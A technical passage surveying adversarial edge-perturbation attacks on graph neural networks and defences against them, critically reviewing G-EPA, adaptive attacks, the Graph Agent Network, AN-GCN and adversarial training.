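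In *Graph Agent Network*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) test graph defences with what they call a secondary attack. The first attack uses an undefended GCN as the surrogate. The secondary attack, run after a defence is in place, uses the defended model instead, so the attacker's gradients reflect the defence. This is a simple kind of adaptive attack, and it can still fail if the defence produces misleading gradients, which a more thorough adaptive attack would repair or avoid.

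### How G-EPA chooses edges

For the second attack they used the general edge-perturbing attack (G-EPA), which Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *AN-GCN*, a paper by much the same group. Ordinary training keeps the graph fixed and adjusts the weights. G-EPA keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the graph:

1. Copy the victim model and freeze its weights.
2. Write down the desired labels Ŷ, with a wrong label for the target and the existing label for every other node.
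3. Replace the adjacency matrix with a trainable matrix H′ = H + Hᵀ, which is always symmetric. Start from the original edges.
4. Run the model on H′, compare its output with Ŷ and adjust H by gradient descent.
5. Turn the entries back into zeros and ones, and repeat from step 4.

For a two-layer GCN, the attacker minimises

Loss( Ŷ, softmax( H′ · ReLU( H′ X W₀ ) · W₁ ) ) + Reg(H′),

where Reg(H′) is the sum of all entries of A − H′. To keep the attack hidden, G-EPA leaves a single target's own edges unchanged, which makes it an influencer attack. With several targets, it may change any edge, but it adds a penalty for links at the targets.

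The Reg term is meant to keep the number of changes small. As printed, however, it sums signed differences, so a deletion raises it and an insertion lowers it. The attacker would gain by inserting more edges, and an insertion would cancel out a deletion. Taking absolute values would fix both problems. Even then, G-EPA would penalise changes without setting a fixed budget, unlike PGD, which enforces one by projection.

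Liu and colleagues present G-EPA as a general form of all edge perturbation attacks. They argue that an attacker can control a GCN's output precisely by changing edges, because G-EPA's formula has the same form as the one for training a GCN and GNNs with enough parameters are computationally universal. But the universality result concerns GNNs whose weights can vary, whereas G-EPA freezes the weights and can only switch edges on or off. For example, in the earlier toy model that gave half the weight to a node's own value, no number of false neighbours could make the label negative. Only an experiment can show whether G-EPA succeeds against a particular model.

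### The secondary attack on five defences

Liu and colleagues tested RGCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, Jaccard-GCN and EGNN, a GNN whose feature smoothing is meant to limit the effect of false edges. They attacked the models first with Metattack and then with G-EPA, with a budget of 20% of the edges. The table shows each model's accuracy after each attack.

| Defence | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
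|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 58.67% → 49.17% | 62.53% → 54.03% | 58.36% → 49.86% | 71.20% → 62.70% |
| SVD-GCN | 57.01% → 47.91% | 57.29% → 48.79% | 54.87% → 46.37% | 81.24% → 72.74% |
| Pro-GNN | 63.94% → 55.04% | 56.24% → 47.74% | 73.10% → 64.60% | 82.82% → 74.07% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 72.51% → 63.11% | 66.21% → 57.71% | 69.87% → 61.37% | 76.39% → 67.89% |
| EGNN | 69.02% → 59.52% | 64.94% → 56.44% | 75.42% → 66.92% | 79.06% → 70.56% |

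The second attack lowered every accuracy further. On Cora, accuracy fell by 8.90 to 9.50 points. On the other three graphs, it fell by exactly 8.50 points in 14 of the 15 cells and by 8.75 points in the other, Pro-GNN on PubMed.

Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. For those 14 cells, Liu and colleagues report that accuracy after the second attack varies by between ±0.73 and ±2.71 points, so the falls should differ by at least a few tenths of a point. Neither the preprint and its appendix nor the conference version that Liu, Li and colleagues published in 2025 explains why the falls are the same, though the cause may be harmless. Without an explanation or a repeat of the experiment, the figures for Citeseer, Polblogs and PubMed are weak evidence of how much damage a secondary attack does.

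The paper also omits two details of the set-up that matter for reading the table. It does not specify whether the second attack started from the clean graph or changed another 20% of the edges in the poisoned one. Nor does it describe what Jaccard-GCN's filter used for the Polblogs results, since that dataset has no node features to compare.

### The claim that secondary attacks mislead 72.8% of nodes

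Liu and colleagues claim in the introduction to *Graph Agent Network* that secondary attacks mislead 72.8% of the nodes under a state-of-the-art defence. They credit the defence to a 2020 paper on robust aggregation by Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, but report no experiment of their own on it. The same number appears in the 2020 preprint of *AN-GCN*, in a table of G-EPA's success rates. The table below shows how often G-EPA misled its targets, by the number of nodes it attacked at once.

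| Targets attacked at once | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | "DeepRobust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 91.5% | 89.4% | 72.8% |

DeepRobust is a software library that contains several defences, so the name does not identify the model. Liu and colleagues attribute the 72.8% to RGCN in the preprint's introduction, but cite the Pro-GNN paper where they describe the experiment. In the journal version of *AN-GCN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) cite the library itself. Including the 2020 paper on robust aggregation, there are four different sources for the defence behind this figure.

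The later paper also changes the meaning of the figure, which refers to 1,000 chosen targets, not to all the nodes in a graph. It describes the nodes as misled "once again", but the experiment in *AN-GCN* involved no earlier attack on them. Liu and colleagues do not report how many edges were changed, so readers cannot compare the rate with results at a known budget. The unnamed defence did help, since G-EPA misled 93.1% of the targets when it attacked an undefended GCN. The figure shows at most that G-EPA, with full access to the weights, can often get past one of the defences in the library.

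### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested defences much more thoroughly for *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. They classified 49 published defences and attacked seven of them: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, a version of the Soft-Median defence. These were usually the most cited in their categories, and the researchers chose them before running any experiments, so they could not pick the easiest to break. They did not include adversarial training.

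They attacked each defence in four settings: evasion and poisoning, each with local and global attacks. The attacker knew the data, the trained model and every part of the defence. The researchers recommend six steps for designing such an attack:

1. Work out how the defence operates, such as whether it deletes edges, adds a loss or changes how nodes combine their neighbours.
2. Look for simple weaknesses. Try edges that fooled a similar model, or test every possible single flip and keep the most harmful, which needs no gradients.
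3. Compute gradients through the defended model. Start with a fast method such as FGA, then move on to PGD, or to Meta-PGD for poisoning.
4. Replace or remove any part of the defence that makes the gradients vanish, explode or disappear behind a threshold.
5. Choose a loss that reflects the attacker's aim, such as the tanh margin for global attacks.
6. Tune the settings of the attack, including its step size, number of rounds and optimiser.

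Step 4 is fair because the attacker changes the defence only while searching for edges. The change lets the attacker find edges it would miss with a broken gradient, and those edges count only if they fool the model with its defence intact in the final test.

Many defences did badly against adaptive attacks when run with the settings from their original papers. To avoid dismissing any unfairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned each defence to withstand the attacks better without losing accuracy on clean data. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

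### How to break SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN keeps only the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix, which removes many of the edges that Nettack adds and wastes much of the attack's budget. Following the gradient through the defence does not work well either. Differentiating a singular value decomposition involves dividing by the gaps between singular values, so the gradient becomes very large and unstable when two values are close.

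Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition with a simpler formula while searching for edges. They wrote the altered graph as A + δA, where δA holds only the attacker's changes, and approximated its low-rank version by

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ Weight(A).

LRA is the low-rank approximation, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each possible edge has a weight that measures how well the edge aligns with the main patterns of the clean graph. The filter will probably remove an edge whose weight is near zero. LRA(A) and the weights stay fixed during the search, so the attacker never has to differentiate the decomposition.

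For example, suppose one flip has a gradient of 2.0 and a weight of 0.05, and another has a gradient of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9. Multiplying gradient by weight gives 0.10 and 0.45, so the attacker picks the second. An attacker who ignored the filter would pick the first. Nettack can also use these weights in its score to avoid edges the defence would remove.

A small example shows which false edges the defence fails to remove. One part of the graph has a hub with 100 neighbours that have no other links, and a separate part has a target with two neighbours. The defender keeps the two largest singular values, which describe only the hub and its neighbours.

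- If the attacker links the target to a node in another small, separate part of the graph, the approximation drops the edge completely.
- If the attacker links the target to the hub, the false edge gets a weight of 1.02, while the target's two real edges get only 0.01 each.

The defence thus preserves the false edge and removes the real ones. A normal GCN gives a hub very little weight as a neighbour, so an attack designed for a GCN would tend to avoid this link. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found in experiments that linking to high-degree nodes was particularly effective against SVD-GCN.

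On Cora-ML, a global attack that changed 2% of the edges brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%, whereas the secondary attack left it at 47.91% on Cora with a budget of 20%. The versions of Cora and the set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that G-EPA exploited only part of the weakness. The secondary-attack table is therefore evidence that these defences can fail, but it may understate how badly.

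Entezari and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on SVD-GCN when they proposed the defence. They collected Nettack's changes in a matrix, replaced its largest singular values and the corresponding singular vectors with those of the clean graph, and added the result to the adjacency matrix. This hides the changes from the filter, but it also creates a dense matrix of fractional edges, which a real attacker could not produce by adding and deleting links. Even with that extra freedom, the attack did less damage than the later one. A defence can therefore survive an adaptive attack because the attack is poorly designed.

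### Pro-GNN and the problem of random seeds

Pro-GNN learns the graph and the weights together under several penalties, so it has no single weak part to replace. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a trained Pro-GNN with PGD, then retrained it on the altered graph. The attack worked only if retraining used the same random seed as the original training, which means the altered edges fooled one trained copy of the model rather than the method in general.

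They solved this by training several copies with different random seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step, which favours edges that harm all the copies. The penalty on singular values makes Pro-GNN slow to train, so they dropped it for the copies, and the attack was no weaker. They also restarted PGD when it got stuck. For poisoning, they started Meta-PGD from edges that had already worked against a GCN, because it made little progress from the clean graph.

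A less persistent attacker would have stopped after the first failure and concluded that Pro-GNN was robust. The effort varied greatly between defences. The first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

### What remained of the reported robustness

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each. For local attacks, the researchers chose 120 target nodes per split, each with one to 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many flips as the target had links. For global attacks, they allowed flips of up to 15% of all edges. At each budget, they kept the result of the most damaging attack.

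To compare robustness across budgets, they measured the area under each curve of accuracy against budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, because a defender would do better to use that network once the GNN's accuracy falls below it. On this scale, 0% means no better than ignoring the edges and 100% means perfect accuracy.

The comparison attacks were generated on an ordinary GCN without accounting for the defence. The local comparison attack was Nettack. The global one was whichever of several methods damaged the GCN most, which makes the comparison tougher than most earlier tests. The adaptive attacks still lowered the measure by another 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

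Under global attacks, almost half of the seven defences were less accurate than the undefended GCN, and SVD-GCN was by far the worst. Most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and the Soft-Median defence kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML, so its advantage may depend on the graph. The local attacks caused nearly all the target nodes to be misclassified within the largest budget, whichever defence was used.

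These results show that the seven defences were much weaker than earlier tests had suggested. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the attacks used only real edge flips against intact defences. The results are weaker evidence for the robustness that GRAND and Soft-Median retained, because a better attack might remove it. Geisler and colleagues had already tested Soft-Median with gradient attacks aimed directly at it, and Mujkanovic and colleagues still lowered its robustness further.

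The attacker in these tests had complete knowledge of the model and the data, which few real attackers have. A company that uses one of these defences may face less damage than in the tests if it can keep its model secret. The evidence also comes mainly from two small citation networks, because most of the defences do not scale to larger graphs.

### Different defences fail in different ways

The best edges for an attacker to change depend on the defence. For example, deleting edges was unusually helpful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median, although most of the changes were still insertions.

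The earlier GNNGuard example suggests why. With two real neighbours and one dissimilar false one, the node had a weighted average of 0.68. Inserting a second false neighbour like the first lowers the average to 0.61, but deleting a real neighbour lowers it to 0.54. With a plain mean, the average starts at 0.30, and insertion does slightly more harm, lowering it to 0.04, while deletion lowers it to 0.07. GNNGuard gives little weight to a dissimilar false neighbour, but it cannot restore a real one that the attacker has deleted.

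Since the defences fail in different ways, edges chosen to attack one may do little harm to another. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested this by applying the strongest global attack on each model to all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. Attacks designed for Pro-GNN transferred especially well, so an attacker could use them to do what might still be considerable harm to a defence they know little about.

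The researchers published their altered graphs as a first test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust, and its designers can learn this without building a new attack. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have passed part of it if the collection had left out the graphs made specifically for that defence, even though the right attack reduces its accuracy to below 24%.

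## Is end-to-end global training the source of the vulnerability?

In *Graph Agent Network*, Liu and colleagues argue that GNNs are vulnerable because of end-to-end training, in which the gradient of a single loss on the output labels runs back through all the weights to the whole input graph. They take the success of secondary attacks as a sign of this deeper problem. Most defences still use end-to-end training, so on this view they remain vulnerable.

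### The case for the claim

Training a GNN and attacking it do rely on the same calculation. Suppose a model multiplies the mean over a node and its neighbours by a weight w. The target has the value +0.2 and two neighbours of +1, and a possible link to a −1 node has strength a, which is zero for now. The target's score is

s = w · (2.2 − a)/(3 + a).

With weight w = 1 and no link (a = 0), backpropagation gives ∂s/∂w = 0.73 and ∂s/∂a = −0.58 for the score s. The developer uses ∂s/∂w to adjust the weight. The attacker uses ∂s/∂a, which indicates that adding the link would lower the score. An attacker can therefore reuse the training program with few changes, and if the developer adds a defence and trains it the same way, the attacker can differentiate through the defence too.

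Because all nodes share one set of weights, global training also lets false edges in one part of the graph cause errors in another, as in the Metattack experiments.

However, ∂s/∂a does not depend on how the developer chose w. If he had set w = 1 by hand, the gradient would be the same, and so would the harm from the link. In the first toy model, which involved no training, averaging in three false neighbours was enough to flip a label.

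### How AN-GCN derives the weakness

For a proof that globally trained defences are vulnerable, *Graph Agent Network* cites *AN-GCN*, the earlier paper that introduced G-EPA. There, Liu and colleagues argue as follows in their equations 4 to 10:

1. The attacker wants a graph A′ on which the trained model outputs the labels Ŷ that he has chosen, so Ŷ = f(A′, X; θ).
2. He looks for it using the weights and the existing edges E, so A′ = Attack(θ, E).
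3. The model consists of an encoder, which computes representations, and a decoder, which turns them into labels. Both read the graph, so Ŷ = DEC( ENC(X; A′, θ₁); A′, θ₂ ).
4. He searches for A′ with G-EPA, which puts a trainable matrix H′ in place of A′ in this formula and adjusts it until the output is close to Ŷ.
5. This problem has the same form as training a GCN, which can produce any labelling if the model has enough parameters. The search for H′ can therefore do so too, whatever the weights are, which leaves A′ = Attack(E).

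Since only the edges remain in the last formula, Liu and colleagues conclude that the cause of the vulnerability is the model's "edge-reading permission".

*AN-GCN* attributes the vulnerability to reading edges, a different cause from the one given in *Graph Agent Network*. If *AN-GCN* is right, a new training method cannot solve the problem. The Graph Agent Network should also be vulnerable, because it reads edges when each node learns from its neighbours.

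### What universality does not prove

The last step of the derivation treats edges as if they were weights. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, proved the universality result that Liu and colleagues rely on. A GNN can compute anything a computer can on a connected graph if it meets four conditions:

- Every node has a unique identifier.
- The functions that create messages and update nodes are themselves powerful enough to compute anything a computer can.
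- The number of layers is at least the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two nodes.
- The width of the layers is unlimited.

A two-layer GCN has a fixed width, and two layers are too few for any graph with nodes more than two steps apart. Loukas also showed that GNNs lose much of their power when depth and width are limited. Even a GNN that met all four conditions would need the right weights for each task, whereas G-EPA takes the model's weights as given.

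With fixed weights, an attacker may be unable to produce some labels, as in the toy model where a node's own value had half the weight. This contradicts the claim that the attack works whatever the weights are.

A budget restricts the attacker further. Cora has 2,708 nodes and seven classes, so there are about 10²²⁸⁸ possible labellings. By flipping 5% of the edges, an attacker can create about 10¹²³⁶ different graphs, and a model with fixed weights gives each graph one labelling. The attacker can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings and does not have the precise control that Liu and colleagues describe.

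Most attackers do not need such control, because one wrong label may be enough. Experiments show that a few edge flips can often cause a wrong label, but the universality argument does not show this. The derivation shows only that an attacker cannot fool a model by changing edges if the model never reads them, which is true however the model was trained.

### Attacks on methods without end-to-end training

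In earlier experiments, attackers did damage without gradients from the victim, some receiving only its predicted labels and others no outputs at all. Linking targets to random nodes of another class, which needs no trained model, also caused errors, though far fewer on Cora-ML than Nettack caused with its trained surrogate. A trained model evidently makes harmful edges much easier to find.

A more direct test is to attack a method that is not trained end to end. DeepWalk, for example, learns node vectors from random walks and then trains a separate classifier on them to predict labels, so the classifier's loss never adjusts the vectors. *Adversarial Attack on Network Embeddings via Supervised Network Poisoning* (2021) lists DeepWalk, node2vec and LINE as methods that learn their vectors without labels.

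Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked DeepWalk by changing the graph before it learned the vectors. They analysed DeepWalk as a matrix factorisation, which let them rank edges by how much harm a change would do. To test whether the attack carried over to other methods, they removed the top-ranked edges and ran six methods on the altered graph:

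- two versions of DeepWalk, one based on singular value decomposition and one using its usual training method
- node2vec, which also learns from random walks
- spectral embedding, which takes node vectors from the eigenvectors of a matrix
- label propagation
- a GCN.

They report a noticeable effect on the other models too, including the GCN and label propagation.

The result for label propagation is the strongest evidence against the claim, because standard label propagation has no weights to train. A node with two positive neighbours and one negative neighbour gets a positive label by majority, but if an attacker deletes both positive links, the label becomes negative. The DeepWalk result is weaker evidence. DeepWalk avoids end-to-end training but still learns all its vectors together, so global training could still be the problem, even without labels.

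Other attacks also work without labels. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) added or deleted 200 edges to test whether changes designed for one embedding method harmed others. The changes designed for DeepWalk transferred best. The graph autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing the graph with a GCN, was the most robust of the five methods tested. One would expect the opposite if training a GNN end to end were the main weakness. However, the attacks were not designed for the autoencoder, and the study measured average precision instead of label accuracy.

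*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (2022) uses gradients from a contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of the graph and needs no labels. On Cora, its poisoned graphs lowered DeepWalk's classification accuracy about as much as Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack did. Gradients with respect to the edges are clearly useful to an attacker, but the loss they come from doesn't have to use labels.

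The claim fits global poisoning best, because Metattack does much of its damage through the weights the victim model learns. It fits evasion worst, because the weights never change and the false edges do harm by changing which nodes the model averages.

### How AN-GCN hides node positions

Liu and colleagues designed AN-GCN to classify nodes without reading edges. It builds on an older type of GCN that uses the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. If these eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix U, the model computes

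σ( U g UᵀX ),

where g is a diagonal matrix of trainable weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The output for node v is σ( u(v) g UᵀX ), where u(v) is row v of U. The rest of the formula is the same for all nodes, so u(v) acts as the node's position. In a chain of three nodes, for example, the two ends have the positions (0.58, 0.71, 0.41) and (0.58, −0.71, 0.41), and the middle node has (0.58, 0, −0.82).

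Liu and colleagues call this the node localisation theorem. Their longer proof treats training as a signal that spreads over the graph with each pass through the data. That analogy is doubtful, since a two-layer GCN combines neighbours twice per prediction no matter how long it trains. But the formula is enough to show the role of u(v).

AN-GCN replaces the true positions with generated ones. It trains two networks against each other:

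1. Draw random noise for node v from a range reserved for that node. The centres of the ranges are evenly spaced, so three nodes would have centres at −2r, 0 and 2r.
2. Let the generator, a fully connected network, turn the noise into a position.
3. Train the discriminator, a GCN of the type above, to give v its correct label at the true position and a random wrong label at the generated one.
4. Freeze the discriminator and train the generator until its position also leads to the correct label.
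5. Move the discriminator's stored copy of each position a fraction q of the way towards the generated one, and repeat.

After training, AN-GCN uses only node numbers and features to make predictions, so an attacker who then edits edges in the graph database cannot change any prediction.

An operator could get the same protection against later edits by keeping a private copy of the training graph and running an ordinary GCN on that copy. In both cases, the model also misses genuine new links. Liu and colleagues leave graphs that change over time to future work.

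The true positions come from the edges, so an attacker can still poison the graph before training. Liu and colleagues assume that the user can train on a clean graph, and they treat poisoning as a secondary question, but they did test it with Metattack. The table shows accuracy on Cora from the *AN-GCN* preprint.

| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | AN-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
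| 10% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 79.3% |
| 25% | 47.6% | 55.1% | 50.5% | 77.9% |

AN-GCN lost less than five points at the largest budget. Hiding the edges after training cannot explain this small loss, because the model computed its initial positions from a graph that already contained the false edges. The attack also did not target AN-GCN's design.

The training procedure makes these figures hard to interpret. Both networks need the correct label of each node they train on, but the algorithm picks a random node without specifying whether it must be labelled. If it picks only labelled nodes, the generator never learns positions for the test nodes, and a test node's number provides no information about its topic. If it picks from all nodes, it trains on the test labels. The paper does not explain how it avoids both problems.

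AN-GCN also does not test the claim about training. Its generator learns from a classification loss whose gradient passes through the discriminator, so the training is still end to end. Liu and colleagues instead removed the model's access to edges at prediction time.

### One agent per node

The Graph Agent Network does change the training. Liu and colleagues give each node its own small model, called an agent, which exchanges information only with its direct neighbours. No single loss covers the whole graph. Each agent has four parts:

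- an attention vector, with one weight for the node itself and one for each neighbour, which the agent keeps private
- a matrix that turns features into class scores
- a matrix that estimates a node's degree from its features
- a vector that scores whether two nodes are neighbours.

In each round, an agent receives its neighbours' features, their last three parts, and some features from nodes two steps away. It then does the following:

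1. Combine the features of the node and its neighbours, using the attention weights.
2. Adjust the attention weights to lower the cross-entropy for the node's own label, with the class matrix frozen.
3. Freeze the attention weights and adjust the class matrix in the same way.
4. Train the degree matrix on the neighbours' true degrees, and train the neighbour score to separate direct neighbours from nodes two steps away.
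5. Move the last three parts towards those of the neighbours, giving more influence to neighbours with high attention weights.

For the class matrix, the fifth step is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · Σ ωᵢⱼ(θⱼ − θᵢ) / |Nᵢ|,

where θᵢ is agent i's matrix, ωᵢⱼ is the attention it gives to neighbour j, |Nᵢ| is its number of neighbours and η is the step size. If a neighbour gets an attention weight near zero, its matrix has almost no influence. This is meant to stop harmful information from spreading.

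As with AN-GCN, the formulas use each node's own label, and the paper does not specify how an agent at an unlabelled test node learns. It could perhaps use the matrices its neighbours send.

Limiting agents to direct neighbours does not stop distant information from reaching them. Liu and colleagues show in their proof that after two rounds an agent's view extends to nodes two steps away, and more rounds extend it further. The limit also does not stop a direct attack, because the false neighbour is one step away.

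Their first theorem also weakens the case for the design, as it states that for any GraphSAGE model, some Graph Agent Network gives the same outputs on every graph. If so, that network makes the same mistakes on every attacked graph. G-EPA misled most of its targets on GraphSAGE, so the agent design alone cannot guarantee robustness. Any advantage must come from what the agents learn or from the edges they filter out.

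### A secondary attack without the victim

Liu and colleagues tested the Graph Agent Network in the same experiment as the five defences, with 20% of the edges changed. The table shows its accuracy.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 77.01% | 70.49% | 80.92% | 82.98% |
| G-EPA graphs from other models | 74.91% | 69.19% | 78.42% | 78.29% |

It had the highest accuracy of the six models in every column, although its lead over Pro-GNN under Metattack on PubMed was only 0.16 points. Under the second attack it lost 1.30 to 4.69 points, while the other defences lost at least 8.50.

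But the second attack differed between models. For each of the other defences, G-EPA used the defended model as its surrogate. Liu and colleagues argue that the Graph Agent Network cannot serve as a surrogate because it has no global inputs and outputs, so they tested it on graphs designed to fool the other models. They describe it as nearly impervious to secondary attacks, but they did not test it against an attack designed for it.

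Mujkanovic and colleagues found that an attack usually does the most damage to the model it was designed for, so we would expect most models to have smaller losses on transferred graphs.

An attack designed for the Graph Agent Network seems possible even though each agent is trained separately. Liu and colleagues note that all its loss functions are differentiable. An attacker with full knowledge could run copies of all the agents in one program, follow their calculations through several rounds and compute how each edge affects the final predictions, much as Metattack does with training steps. This might take a lot of memory, but an attacker could instead use a globally trained GraphSAGE as a surrogate that needs less memory.

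*Graph Agent Network* omits a comparison with AN-GCN. The AN-GCN preprint reports accuracies of 78.80% on Cora and 70.01% on Citeseer with 20% of the edges changed by Metattack. The Graph Agent Network scored 77.01% and 70.49%. The experiments may differ in their details, and AN-GCN's figures have the problem with labels described above. Taken at face value, however, the two sets of results show no clear benefit from giving up end-to-end training.

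Isolating the effect of training would require training the same agents both separately and with a single global loss, then attacking each version with full knowledge of it. Neither paper includes this experiment.

### How the agents filter edges

Once the agents have finished learning, they look for false edges in four steps:

1. Mark an edge as suspicious if a node gives the neighbour at the other end little attention.
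2. Connect that node to an unfamiliar agent elsewhere in the graph.
3. Let this agent estimate the node's degree from its features, and continue only if the estimate differs from the actual degree.
4. Let the agent score the node's links to its neighbours, and reject those below a threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter against Metattack. The table shows the share of false edges it caught and the share of real edges it wrongly rejected.

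| Method | False edges caught, Cora | Real edges rejected, Cora | False edges caught, Citeseer | Real edges rejected, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 85.52% | 5.56% | 82.66% | 7.20% |
| All steps | 83.04% | 0.87% | 79.60% | 1.16% |

On Cora, the full filter caught 901 false edges, missed about 184, and rejected 47 real ones, so 95% of the edges it rejected were false. The attention weights did most of the detection, and the later steps mainly prevented false alarms.

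The filter would be less precise against a smaller attack. If an attacker added 54 edges to Cora, or 1% of the total, and the rates stayed the same, the filter would reject about 45 of them and still reject 47 real edges. It also cannot restore deleted edges. The published counts imply that Metattack only added edges in this test, so the results do not reflect this limit.

The theory behind the last two steps has errors. According to the second theorem, a single matrix followed by a nonlinear function can map any graph's features to any set of degrees. This is impossible if two nodes have the same features but different degrees. The proof assumes that no node's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, which cannot hold for Cora because it has 2,708 nodes and only 1,433 features. Liu and colleagues still report that agents inferred the degrees of Cora's 50 best-connected nodes with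 90.35% accuracy, so the matrix may work in practice without the guarantee.

The third theorem concerns the neighbour score. It states that for any graph, one fixed vector q can identify whether any two nodes are neighbours. The agent joins the features of nodes i and j into one long vector and multiplies it by q. Half of q applies to node i and half to node j, so the score always has the form

score(i, j) = a(i) + b(j).

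Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are linked, and so are nodes 3 and 4, but there is no link between 1 and 4 or between 3 and 2. Adding up the scores gives

score(1, 2) + score(3, 4) = a(1) + b(2) + a(3) + b(4) = score(1, 4) + score(3, 2).

If both real links score at least t, each side is at least 2t. If both missing links score below t, each side is less than 2t. Both cannot be true, so no threshold separates the real links from the missing ones, whatever the features are. Applying a function such as a sigmoid to the scores does not help, because it keeps them in the same order. Since most graphs contain two links like these, the theorem is false.

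The proof goes wrong because it picks two nodes first and then finds weights that give the right answer for them. The theorem needs the same weights to work for every pair.

This also limits what the filter can detect. When an agent scores the neighbours of node x, a(x) is the same for all of them, so b alone determines their order. The agent would rank the same candidates identically whether x is a paper on neural networks or on genetic algorithms. It can learn that some nodes are generally suspicious, but not that two particular nodes are a poor match. A score that multiplies the two nodes' features together, such as the cosine similarity in GNNGuard, can compare the two directly.

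## What do adversarial training and robustness certificates achieve?

Adversarial training trains the model end to end but computes the loss on attacked graphs, so it learns weights that still work when some edges are false. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Most work on both methods deals with evasion attacks.

### Training on the worst graph

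As before, let Φ(A) be the set of all graphs within the attacker's budget. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that

minimise, over θ, the maximum over A′ in Φ(A) of Σ ℓ( f(A′, X; θ)ᵥ, yᵥ ),

where ℓ is the loss at one node and the sum runs over the labelled nodes v. The inner maximum is an evasion attack on the current model. Nobody can solve it exactly for an ordinary GNN, so the developer alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the attacked graph.

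Xu and colleagues tried adversarial training with their PGD attack in 2019 and reported some gains in robustness. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that most of those gains had another cause. In a transductive test, a model would be perfectly robust without having learned to resist false edges if it worked from a private copy of the training graph, like the model compared with AN-GCN.

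The earlier method leaked information about the clean graph through self-training. Like Metattack, it fills in missing labels with predicted ones, but it also trains the final model on those labels, including those of the test nodes. The final model therefore learns what an ordinary model predicted before the attack.

Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training with a GCN on Cora, using PGD with a 10% budget. Self-training alone gave most of the gain in robustness, and adding adversarial training helped only slightly. Adversarial training without self-training could even make the GCN less robust. When they combined both with a more flexible GNN and a training budget of 100% of the edges, accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because the model had learned to ignore the edges and memorise a predicted label for each node's features.

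### A fairer test and a more flexible model

To prevent this, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. In this setting, called inductive, a model cannot do well by memorising the training graph.

They also changed the model. A GCN combines neighbours in a fixed way, so training has little scope to make that step more robust. GPRGNN first computes class scores H from each node's own features and then outputs

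softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H ),

where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix of a GCN. Training adjusts the coefficients γ, which set how much weight the model gives to a node's own scores and to averages over one step, two steps and so on. If false edges make the averages unreliable, training can raise γ₀ or change how the averages offset each other.

The third change was to limit how many edges the attack used in training can alter at each node. Without this limit, an attacker with a 5% budget on Cora-ML can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes, which often changes their correct label. A GPRGNN trained without it on a small social network learned to ignore the edges almost completely.

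Gosch and colleagues therefore created LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node, usually to half its number of links, rounded down. It sorts the candidate flips by value and accepts each in turn if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both end nodes. A node with one link has a budget of zero, so the attacker can neither target it directly nor use it as a false neighbour. This excludes many of the low-degree neighbours that do the most harm to a GCN, so LR-BCD may understate what a less restricted attacker could do.

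The table shows accuracy on Citeseer with a budget of 25%. The adversarially trained models used LR-BCD with a 20% budget during training.

| Model | Training | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft-Median | ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

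Under the LR-BCD attack, adversarial training raised accuracy by 10.9 points for the GCN and 19.3 points for the more flexible GPRGNN. GPRGNN's accuracy on clean data fell by only half a point. These figures are averages over three random splits.

Adversarial training protected best against the attack it used. A GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD scored 64.3% under PR-BCD, above the 60.9% in the table, but 68.5% under LR-BCD, below the table's 70.1%. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, adversarial training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 25% attack from 28.4% to 33.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 40.0% to 37.8%.

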